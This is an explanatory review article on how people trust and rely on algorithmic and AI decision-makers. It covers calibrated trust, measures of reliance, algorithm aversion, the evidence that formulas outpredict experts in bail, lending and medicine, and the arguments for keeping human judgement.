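# Trust in AI decision-makers and the preference for human judgement

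## What it means to trust a decision-maker to the right degree

Trust in AI decision-makers is studied in psychology, law, economics and human factors, the branch of engineering that studies how people work with machines. Researchers ask how people choose between a human and an algorithm to decide a case, how far people follow an algorithm's advice, and whether they do either well. In this literature, an algorithm is any rule-based or learned system that turns data about a case into a prediction, recommendation or decision. Examples include a credit-scoring formula and a language model that gives advice on a case.

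In a typical example, someone applies to a bank for a car loan and can choose whether an employee in the lending department or a program assesses their creditworthiness. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch describe an online survey that put this choice and three similar ones to about 4,000 people. In the loan case, 58.4% chose the algorithm. The survey usually told respondents something about the cost, speed and accuracy of each option. When it left out accuracy, 65% of respondents across the four cases chose the human.

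### Deciding and advising

The program in this example is a decision-maker, because it settles the case. The bank could instead show the program's result to a loan officer and leave the decision to her. The program would then be an adviser whose recommendation she could ignore. Human oversight lies between these arrangements, because the program decides but a person can check, change or stop its decisions.

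The applicant chooses once whether to use the program, before seeing any result and with only general information, such as an error rate or a price. The loan officer sees a recommendation for each application together with the file, and she can follow the program on some applications and overrule it on others. So a finding about applicants who avoid the program may not hold for officers who use it.

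Organisations often use AI as an adviser to keep a human in control, and they hope that the person and the AI together will do better than either alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that in many studies the pair has done worse than the AI by itself. Explaining why requires knowing whether people trusted the AI too much, too little, or in the wrong cases.

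### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the expectation that a decision-maker will do well, while reliance is acting on its output. This distinction draws heavily on research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They borrowed a four-part chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude (trust), which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour (reliance).

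Factors other than trust affect whether people rely on a machine. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A loan officer may distrust the bank's program but follow it anyway because she has forty files to close by the evening.

Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for watching what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and likewise concluded that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A person can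 express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with her.

Trust can be too high or too low, and both have done damage. Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. They also cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automatic navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Some paper-mill operators trusted automatic controllers too little and rejected them, so the mills lost much of the benefit of automation.

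Parasuraman and Riley had named these failures in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is the neglect or underuse of it. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which designers cause when they set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs in one case in 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of cases without a fault. It will produce about ten false alarms for each true one, and operators will learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard to what is left for the human to do.

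Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. Lee and See draw it as the diagonal of a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and the area below it is distrust, which may lead to disuse. More trust is not always better under this definition, and an applicant with calibrated trust avoids the bank's program if it errs often.

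Lee and See added two terms, since a person's trust can be about right overall and still miss important differences. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. With poor resolution, a person trusts a program that is right 99 times in 100 almost the same as one that is right two times in three. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system or to a particular moment. A loan officer whose trust is specific might rely on the program for salaried applicants, check it more carefully for the self-employed, and grow warier of it after a jump in interest rates.

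### Right on average and right in the case at hand

Suppose a loan officer and the program disagree about whether to grant 100 loans, and the program is right in 80 cases. An officer who knows this record and follows the program in 80 cases picked at random trusts it to the right degree on average. She makes 68 correct decisions, 64 by following good advice and 4 by rejecting bad advice. She would make 80 correct decisions if she followed the program every time, and 100 if she could tell which 80 cases it had right and followed it only in those.

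The officer who picks at random follows the program exactly as often as the officer who can tell good advice from bad, so counting how often people follow advice cannot distinguish the two.

Guo and colleagues built a measure that does. Their reliance level is the probability that a person goes with the AI in a case where its answer differs from her own. They then calculate three scores. *R* is the expected score of a perfectly rational person who has the same information, *R*ₘ is the score of a rational person who has to follow the AI at the real person's rate, and *B* is the real person's score. Δ is the amount by which *R* exceeds the better of two simple policies, always following the human or always following the AI. The real person's shortfall then splits into two parts:

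- Reliance loss, (*R* − *R*ₘ)/Δ, comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall.
- Discrimination loss, (*R*ₘ − *B*)/Δ, comes from following it in the wrong cases.

For the officer who picks at random, the source of the loss depends on what the files contain. If they contain enough to expose the program's mistakes, a rational officer would follow the program in 80 cases and score 100. Reliance loss is then zero, and the whole loss comes from failing to tell which of the program's decisions are wrong. This discrimination loss is (100 − 68)/20, or 1.6, so she has lost more than combining the two judgements could have gained. If the files contain no clue to the mistakes, the best policy is to follow the program every time and score 80. Δ is then zero, so the loss can only be counted in decisions. She falls short by 12, all because she relies on the program too little.

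People seem to be bad at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones (discrimination) when they have little to go on except the AI's own explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments of about 40 people each. Participants read questions with answers and explanations from a language model (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o) and estimated the probability that each answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy, which is a failure of calibration.

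The researchers measured discrimination by pairing right answers with wrong ones and calculating how often a participant had given the right answer the higher probability. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same test, so they contained useful information that the explanations did not convey. In further experiments, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

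These models are old now, and most participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers. Specialists reading advice in their own field may well do better. The signal inside the model also has limits. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives a usual range of 0.70 to 0.85 for realistic factual questions, where 1.0 would be perfect.

### Measuring reliance

For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight on advice. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice and makes a final estimate, and the experimenter calculates:

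weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the loan officer first estimates that a borrower can safely repay $100 a month, the program's estimate is $140, and she settles on $110. She moved $10 of the $40 between the two estimates, so the weight is 10/40 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate.

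Experimenters often give two groups the same advice, but tell one that it comes from a person and the other that it comes from an algorithm. People show algorithm appreciation if they give the advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm.

Studies typically find that people give advice a mean weight of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. Psychologists call this egocentric advice discounting, which *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* explains as people giving their own estimate too much weight relative to the adviser's. The right weight depends on who is more accurate. If the two estimates err independently, and neither runs systematically high or low, the weight on advice that minimises the expected squared error is *p*²/(*p*² + *a*²), where *p* is the typical size of the person's error and *a* that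 of the adviser's. The best weight is therefore 0.5 for an equally accurate adviser and 0.8 for one whose errors are half as large as the person's. A weight of 0.3 is too low in both cases, though it would be too high for a sufficiently bad adviser.

The weight people give advice also depends on more than their trust in it. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting both to low trust in the advice and to confidence in one's own first estimate, so two officers who trust the program equally can give its advice different weights. An average weight doesn't show how individuals responded. A mean of 0.3 could come from people who each move 30% of the way toward the advice, or from a group in which three in ten adopt it outright and seven ignore it, and a bank would need to treat those groups differently.

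When a decision has a right and a wrong answer, researchers sort the cases into a two-by-two table. The numbers here are for the officer who follows the program in 80 of 100 cases, chosen at random.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows it** | Appropriate reliance (64) | Over-reliance (16) |
| **Person rejects it** | Under-reliance (16) | Appropriate self-reliance (4) |

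Automation bias falls in the over-reliance cell: it is following a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong.

The columns should be reported separately, because an overall score can rise while people get no better at catching mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall share of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce.

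The table leaves out what the person thought before seeing the advice. If an officer would have granted the loan anyway and the program recommends granting it, the officer is counted in the upper row without having relied on the program. Many researchers therefore ask for a decision before they show the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. They can then calculate two shares from the cases where the first decision and the advice differ. Relative AI reliance is how often people whose first decision was wrong switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people whose first decision was correct keep it despite wrong advice. About half of the reviewed studies used these shares. Most of the findings concern amateurs, since 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers.

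Guo and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which applies to any method that scores reliance by right and wrong answers. If the files give an officer no clue about when the program is wrong, she does best to follow it every time. Researchers who use the table will still count 20 of her 100 decisions as over-reliance, although she could not have known which 20 to reject. With this scoring, researchers can conclude that people accept too much bad advice when those people would have done better to follow the AI more often.

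### The strict and loose senses of algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human over an algorithm, but authors use the term for quite different situations. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, distinguish these situations by whether the human or the algorithm performs better. In the strict sense, people prefer a human even though algorithms generally do better at the task, such as predicting which defendants will flee before trial. In a looser sense, people prefer a human when nobody knows which does better. Some authors even use the term when humans do better, in which case the preference seems sensible.

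Only aversion in the strict sense suggests a mistake. To show that a choice was mistaken, we need evidence that the person gave up something she wanted, and we don't have that without a comparison of performance. Sunstein and Gaffe say that aversion in the looser sense "might or might not be a mistake". They hedge even on the strict sense, because someone may have a good reason to prefer a human judge in a particular case. A person may also want more than accuracy. For example, a retiree may pick his own investments, expecting lower returns, because he wants to make the choice himself.

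Who knows about the algorithm's record also matters. If researchers have shown that the bank's program makes fewer mistakes and the bank has never told the applicant, choosing the loan officer may cost her money, but it does not show that she reasons badly.

The survey by Bambauer and Risch contains both kinds of case. The 65% who chose a human without seeing any accuracy figures showed a preference in the loose sense, and they may have guessed correctly. The stricter test concerns respondents assigned to a human with a high error rate when the algorithm's was low. Of these, 72% switched to the algorithm and 28% stayed with the less accurate human. Some of the 28% probably stayed out of inertia, since respondents tended to keep the decision-maker they started with, and none of them had a real loan at stake.

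### Three views

Researchers and lawyers draw three different conclusions from findings like these. Some hold that preferring a human is usually a mistake, because algorithms often judge better. Others think people have good reasons for wanting a human that comparing error rates doesn't capture. Still others think too much trust in AI is the greater danger, and would rather teach people to doubt a machine's output than to accept it. Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact. The first is how well people judge their own impartiality, given the bias blind spot, which is the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. The second is how much accuracy or money people will give up to keep a human decision-maker once they know how the alternatives perform. The third is whether a human who reviews an algorithm's output makes the final decisions better or worse.

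## The case that preferring a human is usually a costly mistake

The case for deferring to algorithms began with the American psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The psychologists Robyn Dawes and Daniel Kahneman developed it, and its present advocates include the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan. They point out that many decisions depend on a prediction, such as whether a defendant will return for trial or whether a patient has heart disease. Algorithms usually make such predictions more accurately than people do. Anyone who insists on a human therefore accepts more mistakes, and those mistakes often harm someone else, such as a defendant kept in jail who would have returned for trial.

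### Clinical and statistical prediction

Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the facts of a case and forms a judgement, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts, for instance by adding up points. He found about 20 studies that had tried both on the same task, such as predicting academic performance or parole violations. In every study the formula did at least as well as the experts, even though many of the formulas could have been better.

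A formula can still depend on people for its inputs. In one early comparison, the equation's inputs were largely psychiatric staff's impressions of their patients, but the equation predicted much better than the staff did.

Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of human health and behaviour in 2000 and found algorithms about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the algorithm was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%, and the rest were close to a draw. Meehl had put the clinicians' share of wins lower, at no more than 5%, in a 1996 preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The evidence shows that an algorithm is seldom much worse than an expert, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the algorithm nearly always wins. A draw may still favour the algorithm,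 since it usually costs less than an expert's time.

### Why a simple rule can beat an expert

*In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) gives two reasons for the algorithms' advantage. Algorithms are often free of cognitive biases, and they do not show "noise", Kahneman's term for unwanted variation in judgement. A formula weighs the same facts the same way every time, whereas an expert may judge a file differently on Monday morning and on Friday afternoon, and two experts may disagree about it.

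Suppose a loan officer and a formula both score applicants from 0 to 100, and on average both give every fact the correct weight. Events that no file could reveal, such as a later illness, typically put the formula's scores off by 20 points. They affect the officer's scores just as much, but her score for a given file also varies by about 15 points with her mood and with the applications she has just read. If this variation has nothing to do with how the loan turns out, the squares of the two errors add up:

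20² + 15² = 625 = 25²

Her typical error is 25 points, a quarter more than the formula's, although she understands lending just as well.

Dawes argued in 1979 that even crude formulas, such as ones that count every factor equally, could predict better than experts. The experts knew which facts mattered and in which direction, but they combined them inconsistently. A formula applies its weights consistently even when they are bad, so one that penalises applicants for their postcode will do so every time.

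The calculation also assumes that the officer's variation is only noise. If she marks an applicant down because she has learned that his employer is about to close, departing from the formula makes her more accurate. Meehl's example was a man who a formula predicts will go to the cinema tonight, but who has just broken his leg. An expert who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. Letting experts do this improves accuracy overall only if they can recognise such cases without too often finding exceptions where there are none.

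### Judges and bail

Bail decisions in the United States allow a large test of judges against an algorithm. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to base this decision on the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on some of the cases to predict this risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. They then simulated what would have happened in other cases if the city had jailed the defendants the algorithm ranked as riskiest.

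In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" in these estimates chiefly means failing to appear in court.

Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues could estimate this from released defendants with similar records, but the judge may have seen something that the records leave out. Suppose two young men have identical files, but one comes to court with an employer who vouches for him and the other threatens a witness. The judge releases the first and jails the second. An algorithm trained on released defendants learns that men with this file are safe to release, so it will underestimate the danger from the second man.

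The researchers got round part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. The courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know what happened to all 90 whom the lenient judge released, so they can have the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of them to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. In comparisons like this, the algorithm chose better than the stricter judges did.

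This method can only test which additional people to jail. The headline gains also involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so they still rest on estimates. The study was also a simulation, so no judge had to work with the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined a court where judges received an algorithm's recommendations and could override them. When they did so, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most were no better than chance at picking out the exceptions, which Meehl called broken-leg cases.

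The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Sunstein and Gaffe accept that the best judges may outperform it, but ask whether anyone could identify them in time to decide who should follow the algorithm's advice. A defendant certainly could not, though a court that recorded each judge's overrides might.

Advocates do not claim that every algorithm is good enough. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) draw lessons from criminal justice, where algorithms are already widely used, and want economists and other social scientists to help improve the tools for building them. The missing outcomes that complicate the bail study can also mislead a developer who trains an algorithm on court records without noticing that those outcomes are missing.

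### Language models and doctors

Most of this evidence concerns formulas and risk scores, but a Microsoft study also found an advantage for language models. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system started with a short summary and had to ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. A system built around OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, and 85.5% in its most accurate setting, while practising physicians averaged 20%.

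The gap probably overstates the system's advantage in a clinic. The physicians were generalists who had to work without colleagues, reference books or internet searches, and the journal publishes cases because they are unusual. None of the patients was healthy, so the study does not show how often the system would diagnose a disease in healthy people. Developers have since released stronger models than o3, but that does not remove these limits.

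Consistency explains less of any advantage language models have over doctors than it does for formulas, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Any advantage more likely comes from the range of medical knowledge the model can draw on.

### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

If algorithms predict better, people who can profit from good predictions should choose them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether they do in five experiments that paid people for accurate forecasts. In every experiment, participants could bet on a statistical model or on a human, and the model was more accurate.

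| Study | Participants | Alternative to the model | Model's average error | Humans' average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Own forecasts | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |
| 2 | 206 | Own forecasts | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles |
| 3a | 410 | Own forecasts | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks |
| 3b | 1,036 | Own forecasts | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
| 4 | 354 | Another person's forecasts | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |

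In Study 1, participants played business school admissions officers. They read the applications of real former students and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates, on a measure that combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer and later career success. To start, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, another saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next 10 students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

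People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose the model than people who had not, even if they had watched it beat them. Relying on their own forecasts cost them money, since those earned $1.38 on average and the model's would have earned $1.78.

In Study 2, all participants saw both sets of forecasts. Before practising, they learned which of three payment rules applied to them. The reluctance to use the model persisted under every rule and was greatest when a forecast within 20 percentiles earned the dollar. That easier target made people more confident in their own forecasts but barely changed their confidence in the model.

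Studies 3a and 3b tested whether a larger advantage would persuade people to use the model. Participants recruited online predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and the model's errors were about half the size of theirs. Seeing it perform still made them less likely to bet on it. Among those who had seen the model do better, the difference was not statistically significant in Study 3a, but it was in the larger Study 3b.

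People might prefer their own forecasts out of pride. Study 4 tested this by having each participant choose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1. As before, seeing the model's forecasts made people less likely to choose it. But participants were more willing to bet on the model than those in Study 1, who had chosen between the model and themselves. This suggests that pride adds to the aversion but does not fully explain it.

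The groups that saw both sets of forecasts come closest to showing algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because they had evidence of which forecaster was better. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people in these groups saw the model outperform the human during practice. The share was only about two-thirds in Studies 1 and 4, where practice had just 15 forecasts and luck could affect the result, so some people who chose a human in those studies were following what they had seen.

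### Asymmetrical forgiveness

Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the results to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Sunstein and Gaffe call this asymmetrical forgiveness. A driver whose satellite navigation sends her into a traffic jam may stop using it, though she would forgive her own wrong turn.

Participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. In Study 1, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, whereas seeing a human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one, even though the human made larger errors.

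The participants' more specific estimates complicate this explanation. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states perfectly and expected to get 16.7 right themselves. The model actually got 6.0 right, and the participants got 2.2. People who had seen the model's forecasts expected it to get 15.2 right, and people who had seen their own forecasts expected to get 8.4 right. Both estimates were about half the control group's, so people did notice the human errors, but seeing them did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the human.

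People overestimated the model's accuracy even after seeing its forecasts. In Study 1, participants who had seen only the model's forecasts thought it came within five percentiles 28% of the time and that they would do so 33% of the time. Judging by the bonuses, the true rates were about 18% for the model and 14% for the participants, so they overestimated themselves by more. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own rated the model as more accurate, at 37% against 32%. Across the experiments, people who had seen the model err still mostly bet on the human, so a mistaken belief about who was more accurate cannot be the whole explanation.

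The asymmetry may arise because people expect humans to improve. In the experiments that measured this, participants thought the human was better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That expectation can be a sensible reason to forgive a new employee, but it was a poor reason in Study 1, where nobody could learn from the 10 paid forecasts because nobody received feedback during them. A single error can also reveal more about an algorithm than about a person, because the algorithm will repeat it in every identical case. Even so, someone who has watched both perform should compare their total errors, and that comparison favoured the model.

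It is less clear how common the aversion is outside such experiments. Sunstein and Reisch found people about equally divided when they had to choose between a human and an algorithm in various settings. Information about the algorithm made a significant number of them more favourable to it, though it had no effect on a significant number of others. Sunstein and Gaffe also cite evidence that people use algorithmic advice more readily in real judgements than in hypothetical ones, so surveys may exaggerate the aversion. It may also be easy to reduce. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

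### Which causes of aversion are errors

Sunstein and Gaffe list a dozen causes of algorithm aversion, including asymmetrical forgiveness. Several of the others have no bearing on whether the algorithm is right. A loss-averse bond trader may follow an algorithm when it projects gains but look for a more optimistic human when it projects losses, although bad news is no less likely to be true. Confirmation bias leads people to reject advice because it contradicts their beliefs, and status quo bias leads them to reject it because it would disrupt a routine. A general unease with new technology is not evidence about a particular program. Rejecting an algorithm for any of these reasons is a mistake if it has the better record and the person wants accuracy.

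Researchers can mistake a reasonable choice for bias. Drivers for a ride-sharing company tended to ignore an app's advice on where to wait when it contradicted their experience or sent them away from other drivers. Sunstein and Gaffe treat this as evidence of confirmation bias and of conformity, another cause they list. But they acknowledge that the app's designers wanted to make the best use of all the company's cars, not to maximise each driver's income. Drivers who ignored the advice may therefore have judged their own interests correctly.

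Other causes are beliefs about the task or the people doing it, which are errors only when they are false or careless. A cardiologist with 20 years of experience may think she diagnoses better than any algorithm. She could be right, or she could be avoiding the unpleasant thought that software is now better at a skill she spent her career learning. Patients who have great confidence in their doctor may also be right or wrong, and they have less information to judge by. Workers in corporate IT support rejected an algorithm's advice when they foresaw damage elsewhere in the company's systems. If the algorithm didn't account for such side effects, they had good reason to overrule it.

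People also think algorithms are unsuited to subjective tasks. In a 2019 study, they trusted algorithms with driving directions and weather forecasts but distrusted them for choosing jokes or romantic partners. They were wrong about jokes, because an algorithm with data on many people's tastes can predict what someone will find funny better than that person's friends and family can. Romance may be different, since researchers failed to predict from questionnaires which two people would be attracted to each other. Some of the distrust comes from not knowing how an algorithm works, and people became more willing to use the joke algorithm after an explanation. But Sunstein and Gaffe warn that understanding an algorithm can also make people confident enough to overrule good advice.

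The two remaining causes concern what people want from a decision. One is the wish to choose for oneself, as in the earlier example of the retiree who picks his own investments. People may enjoy choosing, hope to learn from it, or want to take responsibility for the result, and none of these is necessarily a mistake. This wish can explain why someone prefers their own judgement to an algorithm's, but not why they would prefer a loan officer's.

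The other is moral or emotional discomfort with letting a machine decide, for example, whether a person goes to jail. Sunstein and Gaffe suspect that this is sometimes a rule of thumb that people have not thought through. If people resist algorithms most when the stakes are highest, they give up accuracy where mistakes do the most harm. Sunstein and Gaffe borrow the phrase "tragedy of algorithm aversion" for this possibility. They propose showing people how many deaths or wrongful detentions an algorithm would prevent. That may persuade someone who had assumed that humans were more accurate, but it doesn't answer someone who already knows the figures and believes that only a person should send another person to jail.

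### Accuracy and the other purposes of a decision

The main objection to this argument is that an algorithm can outperform people on the outcome researchers measured and still make worse decisions. A judge may care more about violent crime than about missed hearings. She may want to avoid jailing one racial group more than another, or release a mother because her children have nobody else to look after them. Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court doesn't account for any of these concerns. A judge who departs from the ranking may be serving another goal well.

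Kleinberg and colleagues tested part of this objection. In their simulations, an algorithmic rule could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. This is a good answer for goals that researchers can measure from court records. It does not address the mother's case, because the algorithm was given no information about her children.

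Advocates can also reply that the objection holds humans to a lower standard. Judges who vary in how they assess risk probably also vary in how much weight they give to a defendant's family, so whether the mother goes home may depend on which judge she gets. To show that judges serve these other purposes better than an algorithm, someone would have to measure how well judges serve them. Without that evidence, it remains unclear which serves them better.

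The objection matters little in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, because the participants' pay depended only on accuracy. It would matter more if a real business school used the model. A school might want students from varied backgrounds, or those who would gain most from the course, and the model's definition of success includes neither. The developers could add such aims if the school could agree on them and find a way to measure them. Some aims are hard to add in this way. In an example from Sunstein and Gaffe, an algorithm recommends the best performers for promotion, and an executive overrules it because one of them would drive colleagues out of the company.

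For people who want something besides accuracy, the choice depends largely on how many more errors a human would make. Someone may accept a few more per thousand decisions to have a human judge, but not a hundred more.

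## The case that people have good reasons to want a human

In a European survey, 64% of respondents chose a statement saying that algorithms might be objective but that they would feel uneasy if computers made decisions about them, over one alternative statement. This unease may be only a gut reaction that people justify afterwards, or it may reflect the fact that error rates don't measure everything that makes a decision good. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) take the second view, arguing that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and perhaps never will be.

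Defenders of the preference for human judgement give four reasons for it. A human can depart from a rule when a case calls for it, can explain the decision and take responsibility for it, can listen to the person affected, and can guard against failures that average accuracy does not show. Each reason might justify having a human make the decision, or it might justify only a lesser measure, such as letting an algorithm decide and giving people an appeal, an explanation or a named person who answers for the system. These lesser measures could keep much of the accuracy that an algorithm adds.

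### Departing from a rule

Officials write rules before they know the cases. Suppose a benefits office refuses every claim that arrives after the deadline, and a claimant misses it because she is in hospital. A program that refuses her has applied the rule correctly. A clerk who accepts her claim has decided that the rule should not apply to her. This differs from Meehl's example of the man with the broken leg, where a person corrects a prediction. Solove and Matsumi complain that automated decisions often rely too heavily on data that can be counted and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision.

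Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz tested whether people want this kind of discretion. In 2020 they ran two laboratory experiments, each with 90 students, and paid participants based on the outcomes. About a third of the students were "deciders" and the rest were "workers". Workers had eight minutes to drag on-screen sliders to the midpoint, earning 10 cents for each correct one. The researchers paired the workers, and a computer doubled the earnings of one randomly chosen worker in each pair. If one worker placed 20 sliders and had her earnings doubled while her partner placed 5, they had €4.50 to share. People can reasonably disagree about how to split that sum, since it depends on both effort and luck.

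Before the work began, each decider voted for one of six ways to divide the money, based on principles such as equal shares, merit and winner takes all. The computer picked one of these votes at random. Workers did not know which rule it had picked, but they could pay 10 cents to choose who would apply it.

In the first experiment, the workers could choose a computer that applied the rule automatically or a human who could switch to another rule after seeing what each worker had earned and who had been lucky. Of the 60 workers, 55% chose the human, 18% chose the computer and 27% had no preference. In the second experiment, the human could still switch but would lose her whole €10 payment if she did. Only 14% of the 58 workers chose the human, 19% chose the computer and 67% had no preference.

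The workers seem to have wanted someone who could depart from the rule. If they had only wanted a person involved, or someone to blame, more of them would probably have chosen the human in the second experiment. But the samples were small, and the students attended a technical university, so they may have been unusually comfortable with computers. Neither experiment offered a program that could depart from the rule, so we don't know whether the workers would have accepted one.

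The deciders' behaviour supports the case for discretion less than the workers' choices do. Only 4 of the 20 deciders who could switch rules freely did so, as did 1 of the 15 who had to pay. All five went back to the rule they had originally voted for. They seem to have used their discretion to apply their own general view of fairness rather than to respond to the particular pair of workers. In the first experiment, workers with a human decider placed 19 sliders on average, compared with 28 for those with the computer. The researchers suspect that weaker workers were hoping for mercy. Because the sum to be shared was fixed, any mercy would have left the partner with less money.

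Discretion requires a person with the power to set a rule aside, but that person need not decide every case. The benefits office could let a program process all the claims and let anyone it refuses appeal to a clerk. That would be enough for the woman in hospital, provided she knows she can appeal and is able to wait. A defendant who has to appeal from a jail cell may lose his job before anyone hears him, so the argument for having a judge decide bail from the start is stronger. The argument for having a person decide from the start is also stronger where exceptions are so common that most cases would be appealed.

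### The fear of being treated as an average case

Patients have a related worry that an AI will overlook what is particular to them. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) calls this uniqueness neglect. Its experiments compared people's responses to healthcare from a human and from an AI, for services ranging from skin-cancer screening to pacemaker surgery. When the provider was an AI, people were less likely to use the care, would pay less for it, and were less sensitive to differences in how well providers performed.

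Longoni and colleagues tested the explanation in later experiments in the series. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

The result for other patients is a problem for the view that the fear is well founded, because an AI that ignored what was particular to each patient would fail other people too. The result for personalised care suggests that many people would accept an AI that took their circumstances into account. A doctor still has an advantage over a program with a fixed list of inputs, because she can ask about things that nobody thought to record. That advantage is smaller over newer systems like Microsoft's, which can also ask questions.

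It is unclear how much accuracy patients would give up to have a human doctor. In *AI Can Outperform Doctors. So Why Don't Patients Trust It?*, an American Association for Physician Leadership article for a general audience, the researchers said people preferred a human even at a greater risk of a wrong diagnosis or a surgical complication. Pezzo and Beckstead reanalysed the data and found that people preferred the human only when the human and the AI had performed equally well. When people knew the AI had the better record, they clearly preferred the AI. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI, and described resistance as one consideration that patients weigh against others, such as cost and performance.

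Putting a doctor in charge of the AI may not reassure everyone. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports two experiments with 2,280 participants in total. The researchers attributed the same advice to a physician, an AI or both. Participants rated it as less reliable and less empathetic when they were told an AI was involved, even alongside a physician.

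### Giving reasons and taking responsibility

When a loan officer refuses an application, the applicant can ask her why and challenge the answer. If she has been careless, her manager can discipline her. A program has no job to lose and cannot regret a mistake. Some people also think that anyone who takes away another person's liberty should understand what losing it is like.

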